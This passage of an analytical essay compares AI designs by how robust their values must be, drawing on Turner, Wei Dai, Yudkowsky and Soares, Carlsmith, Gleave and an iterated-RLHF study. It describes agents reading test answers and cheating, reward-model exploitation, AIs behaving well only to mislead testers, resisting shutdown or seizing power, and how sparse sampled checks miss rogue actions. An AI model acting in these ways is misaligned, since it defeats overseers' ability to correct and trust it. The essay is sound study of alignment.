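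Turner personally estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent grader-optimiser, and about 90% if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent. Turner's reason is that a superintelligent grader-optimiser would fool an evaluator of flower-planting as readily as an evaluator of human values. If the problem arises even with trivial goals, the design is more likely to be at fault than the goal.

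Value-child still makes mistakes. In an example that Turner accepted, value-child reads about brain surgery, overestimates how safely it could make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate on him. Turner claims that value-child doesn't seek out such errors, and that an intelligent agent with real goals tries to avoid them because they would defeat those goals.

A reflective agent considers the likely results of both a plan and the method used to find it. If it knows that its judgment has flaws, it can predict that generating every possible plan and taking the top-scoring one would probably produce a plan that fools it, so it chooses another method. People do something similar. Suppose a genie wrote a book solely to convince you that the book solved a famous problem. You would have good reason to distrust the book before reading it, however convincing it turned out to be.

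The two children's searches can go wrong in different ways. In the earlier example of overlapping features, an attacker who could choose every sign caused a much larger error than the worst of a million random combinations. Evaluation-child is like the attacker, because he studies the evaluator and adjusts his plan to raise the score. If value-child compares plans he came up with for other reasons, he is more like someone choosing from a random pool.

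But if value-child considers a million plans and takes the one that seems best, he will often take one that he overrates, even though he sincerely wants the real thing. Turner replies that no sensible agent plans like this, and describes considering at most three plans in a typical planning session and otherwise relying on good habits of thought.

Reflection also protects an agent only from errors it would recognise. One participant imagined the diamond agent deciding what to think about next. It could simulate other superintelligences, study how to make diamonds, or study how to make liemonds. A reflective agent rejects the simulations because they might manipulate it. But if it values both kinds of stone, it then chooses liemonds because they are easier to make, and it does not recognise this choice as an error.

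Nobody has yet shown how to ensure that training produces value-child. Agents that read the answers from a test's own files behave more like evaluation-child, at least on that task. Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that some training produces much less of this behaviour, though we can't tell from a low rate what a model is aiming at.

An agent that starts out like value-child might also change. Turner's account belongs to shard theory, which describes an agent's values as a collection of learned influences, or shards, each active in certain situations. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo argues that shards lie on a spectrum from simple habits to full agents, and that simple ones can combine into agents that pursue consequentialist goals. His example is ordinary concern for others' welfare, which can develop into a strict utilitarianism that ranks everything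 by total welfare. An agent that had reduced many separate concerns to one measure would have fewer other values to weigh against a plan that scored absurdly well on that measure.

Having several values doesn't guarantee protection either. Turner gives the example of a person whose desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to dwell on how the purchase would help the economy, which appeals to their altruism. One value then produces a misleading argument that sways another, much as happens when people rationalise. Turner expects this to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough for its values to reach a settlement, but offers no evidence that they would.

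### Whether a capable agent can avoid a wide search

One critic read Turner as saying that nobody should build systems that search for high-scoring plans. The critic thought this might be fine if such planning turned out not to be useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, researchers would still need a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger.

Turner answered that agents can plan without aiming at an evaluator's output, and that planning is not the problem. But Turner admitted having no general method for getting the benefits of search without its risks. The same critic doubted that an evaluator inside an agent becomes easier to fool as the range of possible actions widens. Turner thought it does, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps, and more things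 can happen in the real world than in a video game that might mislead a human judge.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about these questions for many years, argued that if one developer's AI gives up searching for the best plan, it will lose a fair contest with another developer's AI that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches through every plan has to spend effort finding plans that would fool it and more effort making sure they don't. An agent that never considers those plans saves that effort.

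Turner's answer works well against arguments that assume exhaustive search, which no real agent could carry out. It is less convincing when an agent searches a large but sensible part of the space. AlphaEvolve considered only a tiny fraction of possible programs, yet it found both new mathematics and loopholes in its verifiers.

In a related exchange in *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*, DragonGod doubts that systems that directly optimise their outputs can compete in complicated environments. Thane Ruthenis replies with a more realistic picture of planning, in which a mind can search over the main features of a plan and leave the details to habit. For example, someone who decides to make coffee doesn't consciously plan each hand movement.

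If Ruthenis is right, learned habits would protect the planner mainly in the details. It might use well-tested routines to build houses and organise a lottery but still search widely over how society should work, and it would choose the rotating towns in that wider search. Ruthenis adds that people mostly drift between goals but can act like single-minded maximisers when something matters enough to them. A capable agent might likewise plan casually most of the time and search hardest when the stakes are highest.

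### Wei Dai's argument from human error

Wei Dai's main objection is that people, the best available example of Turner's kind of agent, still fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies. They do so even though they don't compare all possible plans and already avoid many lines of thought.

Turner replied that most of these cases involve an adversary, because other people shaped the ideas to win followers. Wei Dai thought that many harmful belief systems came instead from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner accepted this as evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than expected, but added that religions and ideologies can evolve to be persuasive as they spread, without anyone intending it.

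Wei Dai then extended the argument to AI. A society produces dangerous ideas fairly often, even though each member searches very little. An AI as competent as a whole society would have to search about as much as the society does, so it should come across dangerous ideas about as often. It might find them more often if it searched further than people do or explored subjects where such ideas are more common.

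The argument makes it hard to rely on value-child's good intentions, because many of the people who led others into disaster had good intentions too. Its weakest step is inferring the danger of each decision from the total amount of searching. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one option in 10,000 is badly overrated and outranks every sound one. A planner that compares a million options in a single decision will almost certainly choose a bad one. If it spreads the same million options over 100,000 decisions with ten options each, it will choose badly in about 100 of them, or 0.1%. Wei Dai would be right that the dangerous ideas turn up either way, but the planner that spreads out its options would get nearly all of its decisions right.

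Human societies mostly search in the second way. Millions of people make separate choices, and when one person adopts a terrible idea, others can argue, refuse to join in, or watch what happens. An AI could copy this by testing ideas separately and on a small scale. But the choice of a social system for everyone is hard to divide up this way. If the planner compared a million arrangements and imposed the winner everywhere, it would be making a single choice from a very large pool. Letting a few volunteer towns try the lottery first would be closer to how societies usually learn.

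The historical record shows that agents with ordinary human values can talk themselves into terrible things, but it doesn't provide a rate that anyone could apply to an AI. The famous disasters are the cases that historians recorded, and nobody knows how many ideas people considered for each dangerous one they adopted.

Wei Dai's preferred solution is to understand what makes reasoning correct, including philosophical reasoning, well enough that an AI could consider any idea safely or at least identify the dangerous ones. That would reduce the risk at its source, but philosophers have long worked on the question without agreeing on an answer.

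### What would decide the matter

Much of the disagreement comes from imagining different agents. The participants did agree about one design, in which the agent considers every possible future h and picks one with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(U(h′)/T) over all futures h′

Here U(h) is the value function's score for that future, and T is a number that sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose T is 1, a million sound futures score 5 each, and a single overrated one scores 30. The overrated future gets e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times the weight of each sound one, so the agent picks it more than 99.99% of the time. Both sides accepted that this agent's value function would need worst-case robustness. The critic objected that nobody could build a competent agent this way, since it would have to know the scores of futures it had not yet considered. The defender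 replied that clever algorithms can sometimes draw from such a distribution without listing every future.

How an agent proposes options therefore matters a lot. The critic compared a planner with someone who generates 10,000 pictures using a network trained on photographs of faces, then keeps the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. The critic bet that all five would show faces, because the generator rarely produces anything else. The defender agreed that this could be safe up to a point. Picking the best of 10,000 applies about 13 bits of selection, since 2¹³ is roughly 8,000, and each doubling of the pool adds one more bit. If getting a picture that fools the detector takes 30 bits, the pool would need about a billion pictures before one was likely to appear.

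To estimate that number for an evaluator of social arrangements, researchers would need a reliable way to recognise the arrangements it overrates. The number would also vary with the subject and with how far the generator's proposals differ from existing societies.

The number of options compared is easier to control. A developer can cap it or require the planner to divide large decisions into smaller ones. But a planner that considers only three arrangements will usually miss the best of a million. Turner's three plans may be enough for someone whose habits already suit the problem, but a planner facing questions that nobody has answered has fewer proven habits to rely on.

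A small pool of proposals is not safe if the proposals already lean towards the evaluator's errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, separates an AI system's ability to exploit a second model that helps train it, such as a reward model, from its incentive to do so. For one scheme based on imitation, it rates the ability as high, the incentive as low, and the overall risk as medium. The ratings are subjective, but the distinction fits the diamond dispute well, since the critic mainly denied the incentive and the defender argued that training can create it.

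The paint example suggests a test. Researchers could train agents of several sizes on a value function with a known flaw, such as a slight preference for blue, then put them in a new environment where paint is available and count how often they use it. If these agents painted diamonds far more often than agents trained directly on the number of real diamonds, the flawed scores would be drawing the search towards the error. The comparison would also show whether the difference grew with agent size. The defender expected training on actual results to carry less information about the value function's flaws, but also to be much slower.

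The remaining question is whether an agent can tell when its own judgment is doubtful. It could treat an unusually high score as a warning, or distrust plans chosen from a very large pool. The correction for the optimiser's curse is similar, but it requires a good estimate of how large the errors are. If that estimate is badly wrong for some options, a wide search may find them.

A separate check for overrated options has the same weakness. Suppose a planner compares 10 million arrangements, of which 1,000 are badly overrated, and the check catches 99% of those. Ten remain, and if they outrank every sound arrangement, the planner will choose one of them. Better detection helps more when the planner compares fewer options, or when the check's mistakes have different causes from the evaluator's.

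A detector could instead reject everything unlike the cases that people have already judged. That would stop most of the errors, but it would also reject the rotating towns even if they were a good idea. A more useful detector would have to identify which unfamiliar features make the evaluator unreliable. For example, it might detect that the evaluator learned about peace between neighbours only from places where people had time to get to know each other, and have people judge the rotating towns before counting the quiet there as peace.

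## How much robustness different AI designs need

A planner that imposes its top-rated society on everyone needs far more reliable values than an assistant whose suggestions people can turn down. Both may consider an equally wide range of options, but only the planner's mistakes take effect without anyone's agreement. Much of the pessimism about AI values is based on imagining a system like the planner, which optimises the whole future and which nobody can correct.

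### The case that almost right is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that an AI could get every human value right except one and still produce an empty, pointless future. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. An AI that had learned every value except novelty might have people relive one perfect experience forever.

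Value fragility is the claim that if two sets of values differ slightly, the best possible future according to one may be nearly worthless according to the other. The usual explanation is extremal Goodhart, since the two sets may agree about ordinary futures but not about extreme ones.

The damage from omitting a value depends on how the values combine. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of resources among ten things that people value, but its evaluator hasn't learned one of them, friendship. The planner gives friendship nothing and each of the others 11.1 units, instead of giving all ten 10 units each. If the true value of the result equals the smallest of the ten amounts, so that nothing can make up for a missing good, the true value falls from 10 to 0. If it equals the sum of the ten square roots, it falls only from 31.6 to 30.0, a loss of 5%.

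*Formalizing the fragility of values* similarly argues that small changes to a system's values usually have small effects, although putting a minus sign in front of them is a tiny change that produces the worst possible outcome. A commenter in an online discussion of fragility gave a simple bound. If a learned score is never wrong by more than ε about any option, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the true best, because the score can overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Fragility therefore requires a large error about some option that the search can reach.

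Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such errors to be everywhere. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, sets out the central argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025):

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one that people would find worthless.
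3. A superintelligence could take over the world and optimise it for what it wants.
4. A superintelligence built with current methods would therefore create a world that people would find worthless.

In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to roughly match people's on the training data but to have their maximum somewhere very different. His argument no longer relies on the AI missing just one value.

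Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on their book's website, that practically every choice becomes extreme for a superintelligence, because it has options that no person or AI has had before. They compare this to modern food, nearly all of which is extreme by our ancestors' standards. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that small deviations in training can become very large once an AI is smarter. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on the website, argues that happy, free people are almost never the best means to another goal, so an AI would have to care about them specifically.

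If a superintelligence would rarely meet familiar cases, a good record on them is weak evidence of how well it would judge the cases it does meet. But an AI can still judge unfamiliar options well, as the Go program KataGo does with new positions in ordinary play.

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a worthless world under extreme optimisation, but he thinks the theory is underdeveloped. It seems to imply that any two people would find each other's ideal futures worthless, because people's values differ slightly too. One answer is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. Most versions of the theory also assume a single optimiser with no rivals. And some values are not fragile. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could accept many different futures, and an agent that cares even a little about what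 others want might leave room for their values.

### An AI that only has to refuse

Carlsmith's main reply is that developers don't need to build the kind of AI for which fragility is fatal. Yudkowsky calls that kind a sovereign, meaning an AI with values so good that people could let it optimise the whole future even though it would accept no correction. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce a safe sovereign, and points out that even one with perfect values would probably take control of the world.

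His alternative is an AI that follows instructions and rejects rogue actions, such as seizing power, resisting shutdown or stopping people from changing its values. Researchers often call this property corrigibility. Yudkowsky and Soares also think building such an AI is a better near-term aim than building a sovereign, but they expect attempts to fail.

A corrigible AI can have quite strange motives, as long as it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets (those that give it a real opportunity to go rogue). On each of these, it must either follow its instructions or do something else that isn't catastrophic. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be useful on new photographs even though an attacker could make it mistake a cat for something else.

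Sorting things with a concept requires less accuracy than maximising it. Recognising cats in new photographs, for example, requires a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like picture possible, because only the second task involves searching for whatever scores highest. The experiments on classifiers support this, since an unrestricted search for high-scoring pictures often found meaningless patterns. Carlsmith wants an AI to use its rules for sorting, the way an honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, instead of looking for the most honest action available.

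Such a rule also applies to the action itself, not to its long-term results. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now even if refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. The rule therefore gives it no reason to seize power to prevent future lies.

Carlsmith compares two AIs to illustrate how much error this allows. One has learned honesty, and the other has learned "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second AI could still refuse to tell the same lies as the first in the new cases that matter, just as two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases but both tell the truth in an unusual real one. To show that corrigibility is fragile, someone would have to argue that a slight error in the rules for rejecting rogue actions probably leads to catastrophe, and Carlsmith knows of no such argument.

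The success of image classifiers supports this view only modestly. In Li and colleagues' tests, even a model that was almost perfect on ordinary pictures did far worse on pictures distorted in unfamiliar ways. Carlsmith says an AI capable of destroying the world would have to meet a radically higher standard than a classifier.

The inputs an AI actually receives can also include attacks. The public sends chatbots jailbreaks every day, and determined attackers still find ones that work. Considering only actual inputs therefore greatly reduces the robustness needed for an AI in a closed laboratory, but reduces it much less for one that anybody can talk to. Carlsmith also relies on limiting what the AI could do if it went rogue, which would help in both settings.

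### The first critical try and the nearest unblocked plan

Developers can safely train and test an AI only where going rogue wouldn't succeed. If they later give it a real opportunity to go rogue, it has to behave well the first time, because a failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Carlsmith concedes that this could be very hard, especially if the AI has been behaving well only to mislead its testers. A commenter on his essay added that an AI that cares only about reward would work well for as long as people could control it, so its good behaviour would be expected and not very reassuring. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that training an AI to be submissive while it is young has little bearing on what it pursues once it matures.

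Carlsmith suggests two ways to make the step smaller. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at the new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking and training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the dangerous cases would look just like the ones it trains on. Random sampling would help more with training than with catching a single disastrous action, because if people checked 1% of the AI's actions, that action would have a 99% chance of being missed.

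A blocked plan may also have a close substitute. Suppose an investor tells an AI to make as much money as possible over ten years, and developers have trained it not to lie. It might find a plan that misleads people using only true statements. If the developers also train it not to mislead people, it might find some other plan. Similarly, when a strict prompt discouraged some cheats in Kouremetis's tests, the cheating agents turned to others.

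As with overrated options, the number of plans matters. Rules that blocked 99.9% of harmful plans would still let through about ten out of 10,000. Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem is worst for an AI with very many ways to take over, which is one reason he wants to restrict its options.

The comparison with sorting cat photographs is weaker when harmful plans can closely resemble acceptable ones. A classifier usually sorts photographs taken for other reasons, but an AI has to apply its rules to plans from its own search, and that search may do better when a harmful plan passes. The AI isn't trying to maximise its honesty score, but a hard search for profit can still find dishonest plans that it mistakes for honest ones.

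The rules also need the right weight. An AI will lie when enough is at stake if its rule against lying has too little weight. If the rule has infinite weight, the AI may become so preoccupied with avoiding even the tiniest chance of lying that it is of little use. Carlsmith favours large but finite weights, which developers would have to balance correctly.

The commenter doubted that training would make such rules part of the AI's main planning. The rules might remain an outer layer, and the AI might still treat an order to stop as one more obstacle when planning how to finish the task. In Carlsmith's design, the AI pursues a long-term result only because it is instructed to, so it should stop when the instructions change. We don't yet know whether training can reliably produce such an AI.

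Carlsmith is hopeful mostly about AIs of intermediate ability. He thinks that if they follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do, they could do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

A corrigible AI could still be wrong about the rotating towns. If someone asked it for better ways to live, it might recommend the towns because its evaluator had given friendship too little weight. It wouldn't impose them, so people could refuse. But their protection would then depend on how well they judged a proposal that a very capable system had chosen and could argue for.

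### Helper models as the weak point

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that vulnerabilities are more dangerous in the models that help produce an AI than in the AI itself. Gleave distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helpers that train or check it, such as reward models and tools that inspect the main system for hidden goals. A main system with good values could be vulnerable to attack without being dangerous, and might even be able to repair itself. But if it exploits a helper during training, it may never acquire good values.

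The risk depends on what the helper does. Gleave rates it as high when the main system trains to raise a helper's score, because exploiting the helper is then a way to succeed at the training task. The risk is lower when the main system only imitates examples, or when developers use the helper only to inspect the finished system. Inspection can still become a target, because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model that fails one check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes without being safe.

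The main system doesn't need to be sophisticated to exploit a helper. In the Go experiments, an attacker that began with random play was winning decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, or after 6% as much when KataGo had a defence. Go is unusually favourable to attackers in that they can play millions of games and learn from each result. A main system can get similar practice from a reward model that scores every answer, but not from an inspection that happens once.

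Gleave also estimated when researchers would solve adversarial robustness, relative to the arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world economy profoundly):

| Outcome | Probability | Main reason for expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% | A new insight, or steady progress as AI becomes more capable |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% | Much more money for the problem, and AI that speeds up research |
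| Never solved | 35% | Attacks keep improving as fast as defences |

"Solved" here means that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a much weaker requirement than being right on every allowed input, since an attacker might still trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade. Gleave hoped for a late solution partly because of the history of cryptography, where attackers broke one code after another for decades before defenders gained the advantage.

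These are one group's subjective estimates from March 2023, and the evidence since then is mixed. The best-defended chat models have become much harder to break, which suggests gradual progress. But new attackers beat every Go defence researchers tested in 2024, and expert testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. None of this evidence directly measures the chance of a catastrophe, so it can't show whether 20% was too high or too low.

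Because Gleave thought robustness would probably come too late, he preferred designs that stay safe when a helper system fails. Developers could avoid training the main system against the helpers that check it, or use several helpers that work in different ways. If three helpers each miss 10% of dangerous systems and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of those systems will get past all three. If the helpers tend to miss the same systems, the figure could be close to 10%.

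### Correcting a reward model between rounds

One critic replied in an online exchange that a reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current language model gives, rather than withstand every possible attack. If the language model learns to exploit a flaw, the exploit will appear in its answers. People can mark those answers down, and the next reward model will learn not to reward them. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human judgments, and the critic expected larger models to need fewer.

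The other side accepted much of this for cases where people can recognise the exploit. At worst, the model would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. The two sides disagreed about how many human judgments would be needed to correct the exploits. Suppose an exploit can combine any of 20 features. If people had to correct every combination separately, they would need about a million judgments, but if the reward model could learn about each feature from one correction, 20 would be enough. Another worry was that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might create a tendency that later corrections would teach the model to hide.

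Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated correction over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, they collected preferences between new answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on those preferences, and then trained a language model to score highly on it. As in OpenAI's earlier experiment, a larger "gold" model provided the preferences instead of people.

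Correction helped a lot. In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the language model had moved just as far from its starting point. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

The best method kept the preferences from every round and restarted the language model from its original version each time. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's language model, it overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model therefore may not repair a language model that has already overoptimised against an earlier one. Gleave had suggested regular resets in 2023, so that a helper would only need to prevent the same exploit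 from working twice.

The experiment supports the critic's reply, but only for a favourable case. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the language model and 70 million in most of the reward models. The gold model was also right by definition, so the preferences used to correct the reward model contained no errors for the language model to exploit.

Real judges make mistakes. Gleave mentions a training process that learned to make a robot appear to grasp an object without grasping it. A judge who believes the robot has succeeded will reward the trick. Developers can give judges AI assistants, but the main system may learn to exploit the assistants too. An assistant could perhaps learn to say "I don't know" when a person couldn't judge the answer. That may be easier than always being right, but the assistant would still have to recognise unfamiliar tricks.

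Some outputs are hard to judge because their effects take a long time to appear. Someone can check a sum in seconds and read a story in minutes, but nobody could see how the rotating towns handle a project longer than ten years until after the first new lottery. Each round of feedback would last one ten-year term, so four rounds would take forty years. People could judge a description much sooner, but it would probably come from the system that proposed the towns.

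### Three designs compared

| Design | Who generates the options | How hard selection is | Whether people can undo mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI | The AI, for the whole future | As hard as its computing power allows | No, because it accepts no correction |
| Instruction-following AI | Usually the AI, for tasks that people set | Hard on some tasks, but its rules exclude rogue plans | Usually, unless it goes rogue or an action is irreversible |
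| Language model trained with repeated feedback | The model, in answer to prompts | Hard within a round, but people can stop and correct the reward model | Yes, if they notice the mistake and can restart the model |

The sovereign's evaluator needs worst-case robustness over every option its search can reach, unless the AI avoids wide searches, as Turner hopes. An instruction-following AI needs it mainly in the rules that exclude rogue plans, and only for the plans and attacks it will actually face. With repeated feedback, the reward model has to stay accurate about the current model's answers until the next correction. Average-case tests are most informative for this last design, if developers repeat them as the answers change.

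An AI's place in the table can change with its instructions. If a government told an instruction-following AI to find the best social system and introduce it nationwide, the AI could obey perfectly and still need values almost as reliable as a sovereign's. It would search just as widely, and people might be unable to restore their old cities and friendships afterwards. Its values could be less reliable if it only drew up plans for one town of volunteers who kept their old homes, because they could leave if they began to miss their friends.
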